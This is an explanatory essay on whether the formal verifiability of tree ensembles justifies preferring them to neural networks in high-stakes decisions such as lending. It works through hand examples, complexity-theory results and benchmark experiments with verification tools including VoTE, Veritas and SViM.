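# Whether Verifiability Justifies Choosing Tree Ensembles over Neural Networks in High-Stakes Decisions

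## The argument and the terms it uses

Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to help them decide about people, and many of these models take their input from a table. When somebody applies for a loan, the bank fills in one row with perhaps twenty columns, such as income, savings, length of employment, age and purpose of the loan. A model trained on rows from past loans, where the bank already knows who repaid, estimates the risk that the applicant won't repay. If the risk is too high, the bank refuses the loan. Researchers disagree about which kind of model to use. Some prefer models built from decision trees over neural networks, arguing that people can prove in advance how the trees will behave.

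A refusal of this kind is high-stakes because the applicant may lose a home or a business over it and usually cannot tell whether the model made a mistake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term for predictions that deeply affect people's lives, such as those used in parole, bail and medical care. She adds that the companies that profit from a model are not necessarily responsible for the quality of its individual predictions. A flaw in the model also affects every applicant with a similar row of data.

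### Tables, trees and networks

Tabular data are data in rows and columns where each column has a meaning of its own. Income means something by itself; a single pixel of a photograph does not. A decision tree sorts the rows of a table with yes-or-no questions about the columns. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example small enough to work through by hand, a bank with five past customers:

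| Income (thousand dollars) | Children | Length of contract | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100.0 | 1 | 20 | high |
| 25.0 | 0 | 2 | none |
| 17.8 | 3 | 5 | none |
| 25.5 | 2 | 15 | medium |
| 39.0 | 0 | 11 | medium |

Their tree fits all five rows and uses only two of the columns. Among customers with a contract shorter than 10, those with an income below 30 get no loan and the rest get a high one. Among customers with a contract of 10 or longer, those with an income below 50 get a medium loan and the rest get a high one. The tree has four end points, or leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangular block of possible customers (a box, once there are more columns), and everyone in the block gets the same answer.

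Single trees tend to fit their training data too closely and do worse on new cases, so practitioners combine many of them into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree on a random part of the data and averages the outputs. Gradient boosting trains the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the earlier trees, and adds the outputs. Although the training methods have little in common, the finished models have nearly the same mathematical form. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) treats both as a sum of trees followed by a final adjustment, which for a forest is division by the number of trees.

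A neural network passes the row through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to it, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A tree's output stays constant inside a box and jumps at the edge, but a network's output generally shifts a little with every change in the input, so there are no ready-made boxes to go through one at a time.

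### Testing and proving

A property is a precise statement about a model's outputs over a whole set of inputs. For the small bank, an obvious property to check is monotonicity in contract length, which means that a longer contract never lowers the loan if income and children stay the same. The training data fit this property, since the five customers' loans, in order of increasing contract length, are none, none, medium, medium and high. Testing the tree on those customers would reveal no violation.

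The tree still violates the property. A customer with an income of 30 gets a high loan with a contract of 9 but a medium loan with a contract of 10. Sharma and Wehrheim found this pair by translating the tree into logical formulas and passing them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. This tree can also be checked by hand. For incomes below 30, lengthening the contract to 10 or more changes the loan from none to medium. For incomes from 30 up to 50, it lowers the loan from high to medium, which is the violation. For incomes of 50 or more, the loan stays high. These three bands cover every possible customer, and the violation is in a band where the training data had one customer. Repeating the check with income and contract swapped proves that the tree *is* monotone in income.

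In formal verification, software does this exercise on larger models. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set or finds a counterexample. Testing runs the model on only a sample of inputs, which with twenty columns leaves nearly all of them unchecked. If each column could take just ten values, there would be $10^{20}$ possible applicants, and a computer that scored a million per second would need about three million years to score them all.

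Ensembles make the case-by-case method harder, because an applicant lands in one leaf of every tree. Suppose two trees both split on income. The first contributes 1 point below an income of 30 and 2 points otherwise, and the second contributes 4 points below 50 and 3 points otherwise. A quick way to bound the total is to add the smallest leaf values from each tree, then the largest, which gives a range of 4 to 6. But a total of 4 would require an income that is both below 30 and at least 50, which is impossible. The actual total is 5 for incomes below 30, 6 for incomes from 30 to just under 50, and 5 for incomes of 50 or more.

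VoTE, the tool that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built, uses both methods. To check a limit on the output, it computes the quick bound first and goes through the combinations only if the bound does not settle the matter. A *sound* verifier never certifies a false property, and a *complete* one always reaches an answer if it has enough time. The quick bound is sound because no real total can fall outside the range. It is not complete, because it cannot establish that the score never drops below 5, which is true of the two trees. Going through every combination is sound and complete, but $B$ trees of depth $d$ have up to $2^{dB}$ combinations, and the method depends on most of them being impossible. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, a later paper by the same two researchers, combines the methods. Its checker returns pass, fail or unsure, and after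 an "unsure" the tool divides the inputs into smaller boxes and checks again.

For decisions about people, much of the recent work concerns sensitivity. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Varshney, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls a model sensitive to a set of features if two inputs that differ only in those features can receive different decisions. It also defines a stricter version with a margin $g$, where the model must give one input a probability of at least $0.5+g$ and the other at most $0.5-g$, so that near-ties do not count. *Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues) illustrates the idea with two invented loan applicants, both 25-year-old men. One spends 55K and the other 50K, and the model confidently approves one and refuses the other.

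Another common property is local robustness, which holds when small changes to one given input do not change the decision. No useful classifier can be robust for every input, because any model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a boundary between them, and a tiny change right beside that boundary flips the outcome. Sensitivity is not always wrong, since a lender presumably wants the decision to depend on income. Someone has to decide which dependencies are wrong before anything can be proved, and a proof covers only the property that this person wrote down. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani make the same point about their own field, writing that robustness and plausible output ranges alone do not generally make a system safe.

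A yes-or-no answer can also hide how bad a problem is, because a model counts as sensitive whether the fault is confined to one unusual part of the input space or affects thousands of applicants. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, address this by dividing the input space into regions and counting those where the decision is sensitive.

### Verifiable and interpretable

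Varshney and colleagues trained ensembles of 500 and 800 trees on a public set of German credit data with 20 features. Their tool answered every question about sensitivity to a single feature within a one-hour limit. The trees have an average depth of 4 to 5. At depth 5 a tree has up to 32 leaves, so 800 such trees hold as many as 25,600 numbers, and each applicant's score is a sum of 800 of them. No loan officer can follow that sum, and neither can the person who trained the model. And yet one can find out for certain whether two applicants who differ in a single column could get different decisions. This is what it means for a model to be verifiable. (It is no compliment to the model: the certain answer may well be that such a pair exists.)

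Rudin reproduces a contrasting example, a scorecard that predicts whether a person will be arrested within three years of release from prison. Three of its five lines each add a point for an aspect of the person's arrest record, one adds a point for release between the ages of 18 and 24, and one subtracts a point for release at 40 or older. The total ranges from −1 to 4, and each total has a listed risk, such as 11.9% for a score of −1, 73.1% for 2, and 95.3% for 4. An algorithm chose the lines and the points, but a judge can work out the score by hand and dispute any line. That makes the scorecard an interpretable model, one small or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. It is also easy to verify, because the plus and minus signs show whether each line raises or lowers the risk.

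Small models tend to have both qualities, so the distinction starts to matter as models grow. Researchers do not consistently make this distinction. Varshney and colleagues open their paper by describing tree ensembles as known for "simplicity, power and interpretability". That description fits a single shallow tree but is hard to defend for an ensemble of 800. Rudin groups boosted trees and random forests with deep neural networks as complex classifiers, and contrasts them with much simpler ones such as logistic regression and short lists of rules.

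Interpretability and verifiability also depend on access to the model. Rudin separates two kinds of black box: functions too complicated for anyone to understand and functions that their owners keep secret. Her example of the second kind is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. On her reading of its documentation, it would be interpretable if the company published it. Verification software likewise needs access to the trees. When a model is hidden, Sharma and Wehrheim train a decision tree to imitate it and verify the imitation. They can test any counterexample on the original model, but a proof about the imitation does not apply to the original. They note that the original may not be monotone even if the imitation is.

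### Where the argument comes from

Törnblom, of the Swedish aerospace company Saab, and Nadjm-Tehrani, of Linköping University, argued for trees on grounds of verifiability with aviation in mind. They were looking for machine learning that could satisfy the rules for safety-critical software. In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications*, from 2018, they observed that most verification research dealt with neural networks, although other models "may be more appropriate when verifiability is important". They proposed choosing models for their simplicity rather than their expressiveness. They credited Bastani and colleagues with a precedent for this idea, which involved training a neural network to play the video game Pong, extracting a decision tree from it and proving properties of the tree within seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani thought verification would scale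 better for trees than for networks, but they presented this as an expectation. In their longer paper of 2019, they noted that no established benchmark compared different kinds of model on accuracy and verification together. They also warned that large ensembles could still have too many combinations for a verifier to handle.

In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who were not considering loans, gave fairness towards individuals as an example of a use that is not safety-critical, where they thought probabilistic guarantees plausible. Anyone who insists on full proof in lending therefore needs a reason that they did not supply. Later researchers have still applied the argument to lending. Varshney and colleagues present sensitivity as a question about protected attributes and social bias, and they thank managers at the State Bank of India for their advice.

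Rudin instead wants models that people can read. She rejects the usual substitute, a post-hoc explanation (an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards), because it may not match what the model computes. An ordinary ensemble of 800 trees would not satisfy her, even if many theorems had been proved about it. She comes closest to the verifiability argument when she remarks that interpretability comes in degrees, from fully transparent models to models under a light constraint, such as having to rise with one variable. A large ensemble with guaranteed monotonicity would be at the lightly constrained end.

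### The five premises

Put together, the case for choosing trees in high-stakes decisions rests on five claims, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

1. **People can prove properties of tree ensembles that they cannot prove of neural networks.** Complexity theory tests this for the worst case, and experiments with verification tools test it on actual models. The claim is a comparison, so success with trees is only half of it. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani themselves cite a proof of safety properties for a 300-node network in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft.
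2. **Choosing trees costs little accuracy.** Only comparisons on the same data can show this, on benchmarks and preferably in the field as well. A large ensemble has to keep up with a neural network, and a scorecard has to keep up with both.
3. **Proof or readability improves decisions.** The evidence has to come from studies of people working with models and from reports on deployed systems. A theorem cannot show that anyone decided better because of it.
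4. **Regulators require or reward proof or readability.** Here the texts of laws and supervisory guidance decide, including whether they mean proof, readability or just a stated reason for the refusal.
5. **The lesson holds beyond tables.** This depends on whether tree models can do the job at all for images and language, and on what researchers have managed to prove or read in the large networks that do it now.

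A lender who wants to defend choosing trees on the merits needs provability, small accuracy losses and better decisions. A legal requirement for proof would be a reason to choose trees even if proof never changed a decision, and the case for using them in lending can stand even if nothing carries over to language models. But evidence about interpretable models does not automatically apply to verifiable ones, or the reverse. Rudin's examples of short models that predict well do not show that 800 trees match a neural network, and a proof about 800 trees does not help an applicant understand why the bank rejected them.

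## Theory: how hard it is to prove properties of trees and of networks

A geometric intuition supports the first premise, that tree ensembles allow proofs that neural networks do not. Each leaf covers a box of possible inputs, so an applicant falls into one box in every tree, and the overlap of those boxes is a smaller box.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, use the term output configuration for a choice of one leaf per tree that at least one possible input reaches. All applicants inside a configuration's box reach the same leaves, so they get the same total. The ensemble has finitely many configurations even though there are infinitely many possible incomes, so a verifier that checks every configuration covers every possible applicant.

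### A tree ensemble worked by hand

Suppose a lender uses two trees and approves a loan if the sum of their outputs is positive. Tree 1 contributes −1 if income is below 30 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 contributes −0.5 if the applicant is younger than 25. For everyone else, it contributes +0.5 if debt is below 10 and −1.5 otherwise. Tree 1 has two leaves and Tree 2 has three, so there are six combinations of leaves.

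| Income | Age | Debt | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 30 | below 25 | any | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | refuse |
| below 30 | 25 or more | below 10 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | refuse |
| below 30 | 25 or more | 10 or more | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | refuse |
| 30 or more | below 25 | any | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | approve |
| 30 or more | 25 or more | below 10 | +1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | approve |
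| 30 or more | 25 or more | 10 or more | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | refuse |

Age alone can change the decision for some applicants. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 is approved at age 24 but refused at 25. This can happen only when an approved row and a refused row have overlapping ranges for both income and debt. The fourth and sixth rows are the only such pair, which proves that age never affects the decision when income is below 30 or debt is below 10.

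Devos and colleagues treat fairness questions of this kind as a search for two inputs that differ only in the chosen attribute and whose outputs are as far apart as possible. In this example the gap is 1 point for every applicant, because turning 25 adds a point if debt is low and subtracts one if debt is high. But the decision changes in only one of the four combinations of income and debt, so a check for refusals has to include the approval threshold.

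All six combinations are possible here because the two trees share no column. In an ensemble with hundreds of trees and only twenty columns, many trees split on the same columns, so most of the $2^{dB}$ combinations for $B$ trees of depth $d$ are usually impossible.

Boxes make the impossible combinations quick to detect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region. Most shapes lack this property (the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs, but no point lies on all three). A verifier can therefore work through the ensemble tree by tree, storing the overlap so far as a single box, and abandon a combination as soon as the next leaf does not overlap it.

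Proving properties of a single tree is easy. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that checks local robustness in time proportional to the size of the tree. It measures how far an applicant's values would have to change to reach each leaf with a different decision, and takes the smallest distance. Sensitivity is also easy to check, since comparing leaves in pairs is enough, and a tree with 32 leaves has only 496 pairs.

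For $B$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each and $p$ columns, Chen and colleagues show that exact robustness verification takes time of the order of

$$\min\{L^B,\ (2BL)^p\}.$$

The first term counts combinations of leaves. The second reflects how the ensemble's thresholds divide the input space. There are fewer than $BL$ thresholds, so they cut each column into at most $BL$ intervals and the whole space into at most $(BL)^p$ cells. With few trees or few columns, one of the two terms stays manageable. But for 800 trees of 32 leaves, the second term is about $10^{14}$ with three columns and about $10^{94}$ with twenty. The smaller of the two terms is only an upper limit on the work, but for a lender's table it is far too large to guarantee that verification will be practical.

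### The same exercise for a network

The nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero is called ReLU, written $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x)$. A unit that uses it is active when it passes a positive value on unchanged, and inactive when it outputs zero. Consider a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two ReLU units, both of which receive $x$. The output is the first unit minus the second:

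$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

This difference is always 0. But if a verifier tracks only the range of each unit, it knows that each output lies between 0 and 1, so it can conclude only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is sound but too loose to prove that the output stays near zero, because it ignores the fact that both units receive the same $x$. The quick bound for trees fails for the same reason, since it adds up leaf values that no single applicant can receive together.

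One fix is to split the problem into cases. If $x$ is negative, both units are inactive, and the difference is $0-0=0$. If $x$ is positive, both are active, but ranges alone still give [0, 1] minus [0, 1], which is −1 to 1. The verifier also has to write both outputs in terms of $x$. The difference in the active case is then $x-x=0$, and the two cases together prove the property.

Using symbols without splitting into cases removes only part of the imprecision. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU lies inside a triangle bounded by the lines $y=0$, $y=x$ and $y=(x+1)/2$. If a verifier replaces each unit with that triangle and keeps $x$ as a shared symbol, it can prove only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Chen and colleagues note that most efficient verifiers for networks rely on convex relaxations, of which this triangle is an example. These relaxations avoid case-splitting but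 lose precision.

Trees have an advantage here. Once a verifier has determined which leaf applies in every tree, the ensemble's output is a fixed number. For a network, the verifier determines which units are active and gets a linear formula, which applies over a region with slanted sides rather than a box. It must then find the formula's largest value over that region by linear programming, which is routine but takes more computation than comparing the ends of intervals.

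The number also makes it easier to match a proof to the software that actually runs. Computers round their arithmetic, so Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built their verifier to make the same rounding errors as the model. It uses the same 32-bit numbers as the training libraries and adds up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees.

Each ReLU unit is either active or inactive, so $n$ units have up to $2^n$ activation patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) worked with aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 ReLU units each, which allows about $2\times10^{90}$ patterns per network. As with trees, many of these patterns are impossible. For example, two units could have four patterns, but only two occur in the toy network because its units are always both active or both inactive.

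Reluplex, the algorithm that Katz and colleagues introduced, first solves the linear part of the problem, temporarily letting some units violate the ReLU rule. It then corrects the violations one by one and splits a unit into its two cases only when the corrections fail to resolve it. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how the algorithm avoids further splits. It can often derive from the linear equations that a unit is always active or always inactive in the region being checked, so that unit never needs splitting.

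### Why no method is fast on every model

Clever searches reduce the number of cases on particular models, but the question in complexity theory is whether some method could be fast on all of them. "Fast" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which anyone can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, however long the evidence took to find. Deciding whether a model has a counterexample is in NP, because checking a proposed counterexample only means running the model on it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

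Researchers prove a verification problem NP-hard by building a model that encodes a problem already known to be NP-hard. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) does this for tree ensembles, using 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "$x_0$ is true, or $x_1$ is false, or $x_2$ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

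Kantchelian and colleagues turn each clause of a 3-SAT instance into a tree that tests the clause's three variables. In each tree, exactly one path makes the clause false. If there are 13 clauses, that path's leaf has the value −13 and every other leaf has the value +1. An assignment that satisfies all 13 clauses scores 13, while one that fails any clause scores at most 12 − 13 = −1. Deciding whether this ensemble ever produces a positive total is therefore the same as solving the 3-SAT instance. Finding the smallest change that flips a decision includes this problem, so exact robustness verification is also hard, however one measures the size of a change.

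Katz and colleagues encode the same problem in a ReLU network. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 where an alternative holds and 0 where it doesn't, then

$$y=1-\max(0,\ 1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

is 1 when at least one alternative holds and 0 when none does. The network adds up these values, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can equal the number of clauses. Network inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the construction includes extra units that force each input close to one end or the other.

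These two results undercut the strongest form of the first premise. Both problems are NP-complete, so each can be translated into the other in polynomial time. A complete verifier that was fast on every tree ensemble would therefore give us one that was fast on every ReLU network.

### Sensitivity with the smallest possible trees

A robustness check starts from a known applicant, so the verifier can discard every leaf that lies too far away. In a sensitivity check both applicants are unknown, which is why Varshney and colleagues regard it as the harder problem. Ahmad and colleagues had already shown that checking sensitivity is NP-hard for trees of depth 3 or more. Varshney and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard for shallower trees too, even at depth 1, where each tree has a single split.

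The proof starts from subset sum, another classic NP-complete problem: given a list of whole numbers and a target $k$, decide whether some of the numbers add up to exactly $k$. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5 and 9, and the target 12. Each number gets a yes-or-no column and a tree of depth 1, which contributes the number if the column is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". An applicant's answers therefore select a subset, and the outputs of these three trees add up to its sum. One more column, $f'$, gets a tree that contributes $-k-0.5$ for "no" and $-k+0.5$ for "yes", which is −12.5 or −11.5 here.

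If the chosen numbers add up to $s$, the total is $s-12.5$ or $s-11.5$, depending on $f'$. Flipping $f'$ changes the sign only if $s$ lies between 11.5 and 12.5, and since $s$ is a whole number, it must be 12. The subset 3 and 9 adds up to 12, giving totals of −0.5 and +0.5, so the ensemble is sensitive to $f'$. If the target were 10, the ensemble would not be sensitive to $f'$, because the possible sums are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17. In general, the ensemble is sensitive to $f'$ exactly when the subset-sum problem has a solution. The argument also holds if the flip must be confident, because multiplying every leaf value by the same large factor pushes the two probabilities towards 0 and 1.

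A model can be interpretable and still hard to verify. When every tree reads a single column, the ensemble's score is a sum of one step-shaped curve per column, and anyone can plot those curves. Explainable boosting machines, tree-based models designed for readability, have nearly this form, with a few added terms for pairs of columns. A reader can see from the plot that $f'$ is worth 1 point. It is harder to prove whether that point can ever decide a case, because the answer depends on which totals the other columns can reach. The difficulty of a proof depends on the property at least as much as on the model. Monotonicity, for example, is easy to check in the same ensemble, because the score never decreases with a column if and only if that column's curve never falls.

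The depth-1 result is also weaker in practice because it relies on subset sum, which is hard only when the numbers are very large. If they are small, a program can list the totals reachable with the first number, then with the first two, and so on, and the list never gets long. The same method quickly decides sensitivity for depth-1 ensembles whose leaf values are whole numbers of modest size, such as the points on a scorecard. Deeper trees remain hard even when leaf values are small, because Kantchelian and colleagues' construction uses only small values.

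Varshney and colleagues give their own polynomial-time case, for depth-1 ensembles in which only a few columns have to stay equal between the two applicants. The method groups the trees by column and computes the lowest and highest contribution that the columns that may differ can make. It then goes through every combination of values for the fixed columns and checks whether any leaves the total close enough to zero for the other columns to make it either positive or negative. But a lender asking about age wants every other column to stay equal. With 800 depth-1 trees spread evenly over 20 columns, each column has 41 possible contributions, and the 19 fixed columns have about $4\times10^{30}$ combinations. The method suits the opposite question of whether a large group of columns can overturn the decision that the few others imply.

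### The cost of computing an explanation

A separate line of research applies the same theory to explanations of single decisions. For example, the lender's two trees refuse a 40-year-old with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. A *sufficient reason* is a set of columns whose values settle the decision whatever values the other columns have. Age and debt are a sufficient reason here, though neither is enough alone, because they fix tree 2 at −1.5 and even the best income adds only 1. The *minimum change* is one column, since lowering the debt below 10 would get the loan approved.

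Other queries involve counting. If income stays at 50 and age and debt are each equally likely to fall on either side of their thresholds, three of the four combinations lead to approval. *Shapley values* are a popular way to divide credit for an output among the columns. A column's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when we learn that column's value, averaged over all the orders in which we could learn the columns.

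*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard several of these queries are for single trees and ReLU networks. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to ensembles. The table combines their results. coNP is like NP, except that the checkable evidence is for a "no" answer instead of a "yes". #P covers counting problems, and researchers believe $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder than NP.

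| Query | One tree | Tree ensemble | Ensemble, number of trees fixed | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial | coNP-complete | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Find the minimum change | polynomial | NP-complete | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count the approvals | polynomial | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |
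| Compute a Shapley value | polynomial | #P-hard | polynomial | #P-hard |

The columns for ensembles and networks are identical. In this theory, only single trees and ensembles of a few trees have any advantage over networks. Even for a single tree, the textbook example of a readable model, there is no known fast method for finding the shortest reason for a decision. Barceló and colleagues find the reverse for a plain weighted sum of the inputs, where the shortest reason is easy to find but counting is hard, so neither simple model is easier to analyze on every query.

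Bassan and colleagues also show that the queries stay hard for trees of constant size if the number of trees can grow. They conclude that a few deep trees are easier to explain than many shallow ones. Gradient boosting usually produces many shallow trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe typical boosted trees as 2 to 10 levels deep, with complexity added by using more trees. The exponent in the "polynomial" entries of the fourth column grows with the number of trees, so the polynomial bound is of no practical use for 800 trees.

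Bassan and colleagues contrast this fourth column with networks, where the queries are hard even for a single network. That comparison is a little unfair, because the single network can be any size. If we fix the number of ReLU units instead, checking robustness over numerical columns also takes polynomial time, since $n$ units leave at most $2^n$ linear programs to solve. Small models of either kind are tractable in this sense.

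In both papers, "interpretable" means that a computer can find the explanation quickly. Barceló and colleagues say they do not offer this as the definitive meaning, since most definitions involve human judgement. A program might find the shortest sufficient reason for a refusal in a millisecond, but a reason involving 14 columns would be of little use to the applicant.

### Applying worst-case results to a choice of model

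The hardness results imply that, unless P equals NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every large ensemble. A vendor who claims all three has either restricted the models or left something out. Devos and colleagues work within this limit by using a search that maintains an upper and a lower bound on the ensemble's largest output and narrows the gap for as long as it runs. If the upper bound for an applicant's near neighbours falls below the approval threshold, the refusal is robust, and the search can stop without finding the exact maximum.

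The same results are a poor basis for choosing between two particular models. NP-hardness means that every fast method fails on *some* members of a family, and the proofs use artificial members whose leaves and weights are arranged to encode a logic puzzle. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that ensembles produced by common training methods may be easy to analyse in practice. Katz and colleagues make a similar point about networks, since they could ignore or discard many of the ReLU units in their experiments. A bank's network could therefore be easier to verify than its tree ensemble without contradicting the theory.

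A lender who needs a guarantee in advance can still get one by limiting the model to a single tree, a handful of columns, or a scorecard with small whole-number points. Such guarantees are a good reason to prefer small models, and some of them also apply to small networks. They don't apply to an ensemble of 800 trees on 20 columns. Any advantage that ensemble has over a network must come from how verifiers perform on models people have actually trained.

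## Experiments with verification tools

A typical credit model has about twenty columns and several hundred shallow trees. Theory doesn't guarantee a proof for a model that large, so researchers have tested verifiers on trained models to see which proofs are practical.

Tests of VoTE, the tool that works through the combinations of leaves, provide a modest baseline. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani ran it on models that predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. These models take six inputs, including the vehicles' relative position and rotation speeds. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoTE checked whether shifting the inputs by up to 5% could produce a wrong prediction. The table shows four of the models.

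| Model | Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Robust test cases | Time for all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 25 | 5 | 93.8% | 40.4% | 2 seconds |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 9 minutes |
| Random forest | 25 | 10 | 90.0% | 50.3% | 5 minutes |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |

VoTE finished every check, but most of the results were unfavourable. The most accurate model in the table was robust in only a third of the cases.

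Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani then retrained the models with 25 noisy copies of each training row. Robustness rose by up to 10.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2. But verifying the deepest forest took almost 15 hours, up from 42 minutes. In the original forests, many branches had stopped well short of the maximum depth, and the noisy data made them grow longer. Two forests with the same number of trees and the same depth limit can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

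The number of columns matters even more. On images of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, VoTE could list every possible combination for four trees of depth 10, but Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani stopped the run with five trees after 72 hours. Paths through trees that use different pixels rarely conflict, so the verifier can discard few combinations. Yet VoTE could check 300 boosted trees of depth 5 in 26 minutes when the noise affected only a 5-by-5 patch of the image at a time.

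The later *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) shows how suddenly verification can become harder as ensembles grow. In its experiments, every pixel could change slightly, and the tool had 60 seconds per image. The whole test set took 3 seconds for a forest of 25 trees of depth 5, but over two hours for one of 75 trees, with 84 images (less than 1%) left unresolved. Boosted trees were easier to verify, with an ensemble of 100 trees of depth 10 taking 83 seconds, but one of 150 trees took almost two hours. Using 32 processor cores cut the longest run to about five minutes, because each image can be checked separately.

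### Useful answers from an unfinished search

Devos and colleagues call their search with two bounds Veritas. To find the ensemble's highest score, it goes through the trees in order and selects one leaf from each. It estimates the most a partial selection can score by adding the values of the selected leaves to the highest leaf value in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that overlap the current box. If the selected leaves add up to 0.4 and the best available leaves in the remaining trees add up to 1.1, no completion of that selection can score more than 1.5. Veritas always extends the partial selection with the highest estimate, so that estimate is also an upper bound for the whole ensemble.

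To get a lower bound, Veritas gives less weight to the optimistic part. At half weight, the estimate above falls from 1.5 to 0.95. The estimate falls less for partial choices with many leaves already fixed, so the search soon completes one of them. If that one scores 0.9, the maximum lies between 0.9 and 1.5. Veritas then raises the weight step by step, and the two bounds move closer together.

Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, the earlier tool by Chen and colleagues, on 2,160 random problems from each of four datasets, including one of insurance claims with 130 columns. The ensembles had 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8, and each tool had 30 seconds per problem on a desktop computer. Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as MERGE. It also reached MERGE's best bound faster than MERGE did in 98% of cases (90% on the particle physics dataset), and more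 than 1,000 times faster in 15% to 25% of cases.

When the tool did not find the exact maximum, the gap between its lower and upper bounds was usually at most half of the upper bound. Bounds this far apart are still enough to answer a yes-or-no question unless the approval threshold lies between them.

### Sensitivity in models the size of a lender's

Most of these tests examined inputs close to a known one or the maximum of a single score. SViM, which Varshney and colleagues built, checks sensitivity, such as whether age can decide a case. It uses mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimizing under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

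SViM gives each yes-or-no question in the ensemble a variable that is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and gives each leaf a variable that is 1 if the applicant lands there. It repeats this encoding for a second applicant, then adds equations that require the two applicants' answers to match on every question except those about the column under test.

Much of SViM's speed comes from identifying leaves that cannot contribute to the difference between the two applicants' scores. If the path to a leaf never tests age, either both applicants reach that leaf or neither does, so it adds the same amount to both scores. In the earlier example with two trees, the first tree tests only income, so it can be ignored when checking the effect of age. SViM adds equations that encode such facts. The equations don't change the set of solutions, but they save the solver from having to derive these facts.

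Varshney and colleagues tested SViM on 36 ensembles from 18 datasets. For the models with two possible outcomes, they ran 1,290 queries about single columns, using one processor core and a one-hour limit per query. SViM completed all of them. The older tool by Ahmad and colleagues timed out on 205, and a version of Kantchelian and colleagues' encoding without the new equations timed out on 153. On average, SViM was about five times as fast as the older tool and eight times as fast as the encoding without the new equations.

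The paper describes this as scaling to "up to 800 trees of depth 8", but none of the listed ensembles has both 800 trees and a depth of 8. Those of depth 8 have only 60 trees, and those with 800 trees are shallower and were trained on the German credit data.

SViM also answered all 538 questions about models with more than two outcomes, including ensembles of 100 trees for images with 784 pixels. VoTE could not list the combinations for five trees on such images, but SViM's task was easier in one respect, because it only had to determine whether a single pixel could change the outcome. How well a tool handles one property does not predict how well it handles others. For example, when Varshney and colleagues adapted a version of Veritas to check sensitivity in models with several outcomes, it timed out on all but two questions.

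The tests of SViM counted only reversals with a margin of 0.5, 1 or 1.5, so a "no" does not rule out smaller reversals. These margins cannot be in probability, since 0.5 above an even chance is already certainty. They presumably refer to the raw score, where a margin of 0.5 means that one applicant has a probability of at least 62% and the other at most 38%. The results therefore show that SViM can rule out clear reversals in a model of realistic size, but not how fast it can check the stricter property that a column never changes any decision.

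### Counterexamples that resemble nobody

When SViM finds a counterexample, the two people in it may be impossible. Varshney and colleagues tested whether age affected the predictions of a model trained on census data. The prediction changed between the ages of 66 and 86 for a person who had never worked, had a job in transport and worked 92 hours a week. The counterexample is mathematically valid, but it gives a lender no reason to think the model will treat any actual applicant badly.

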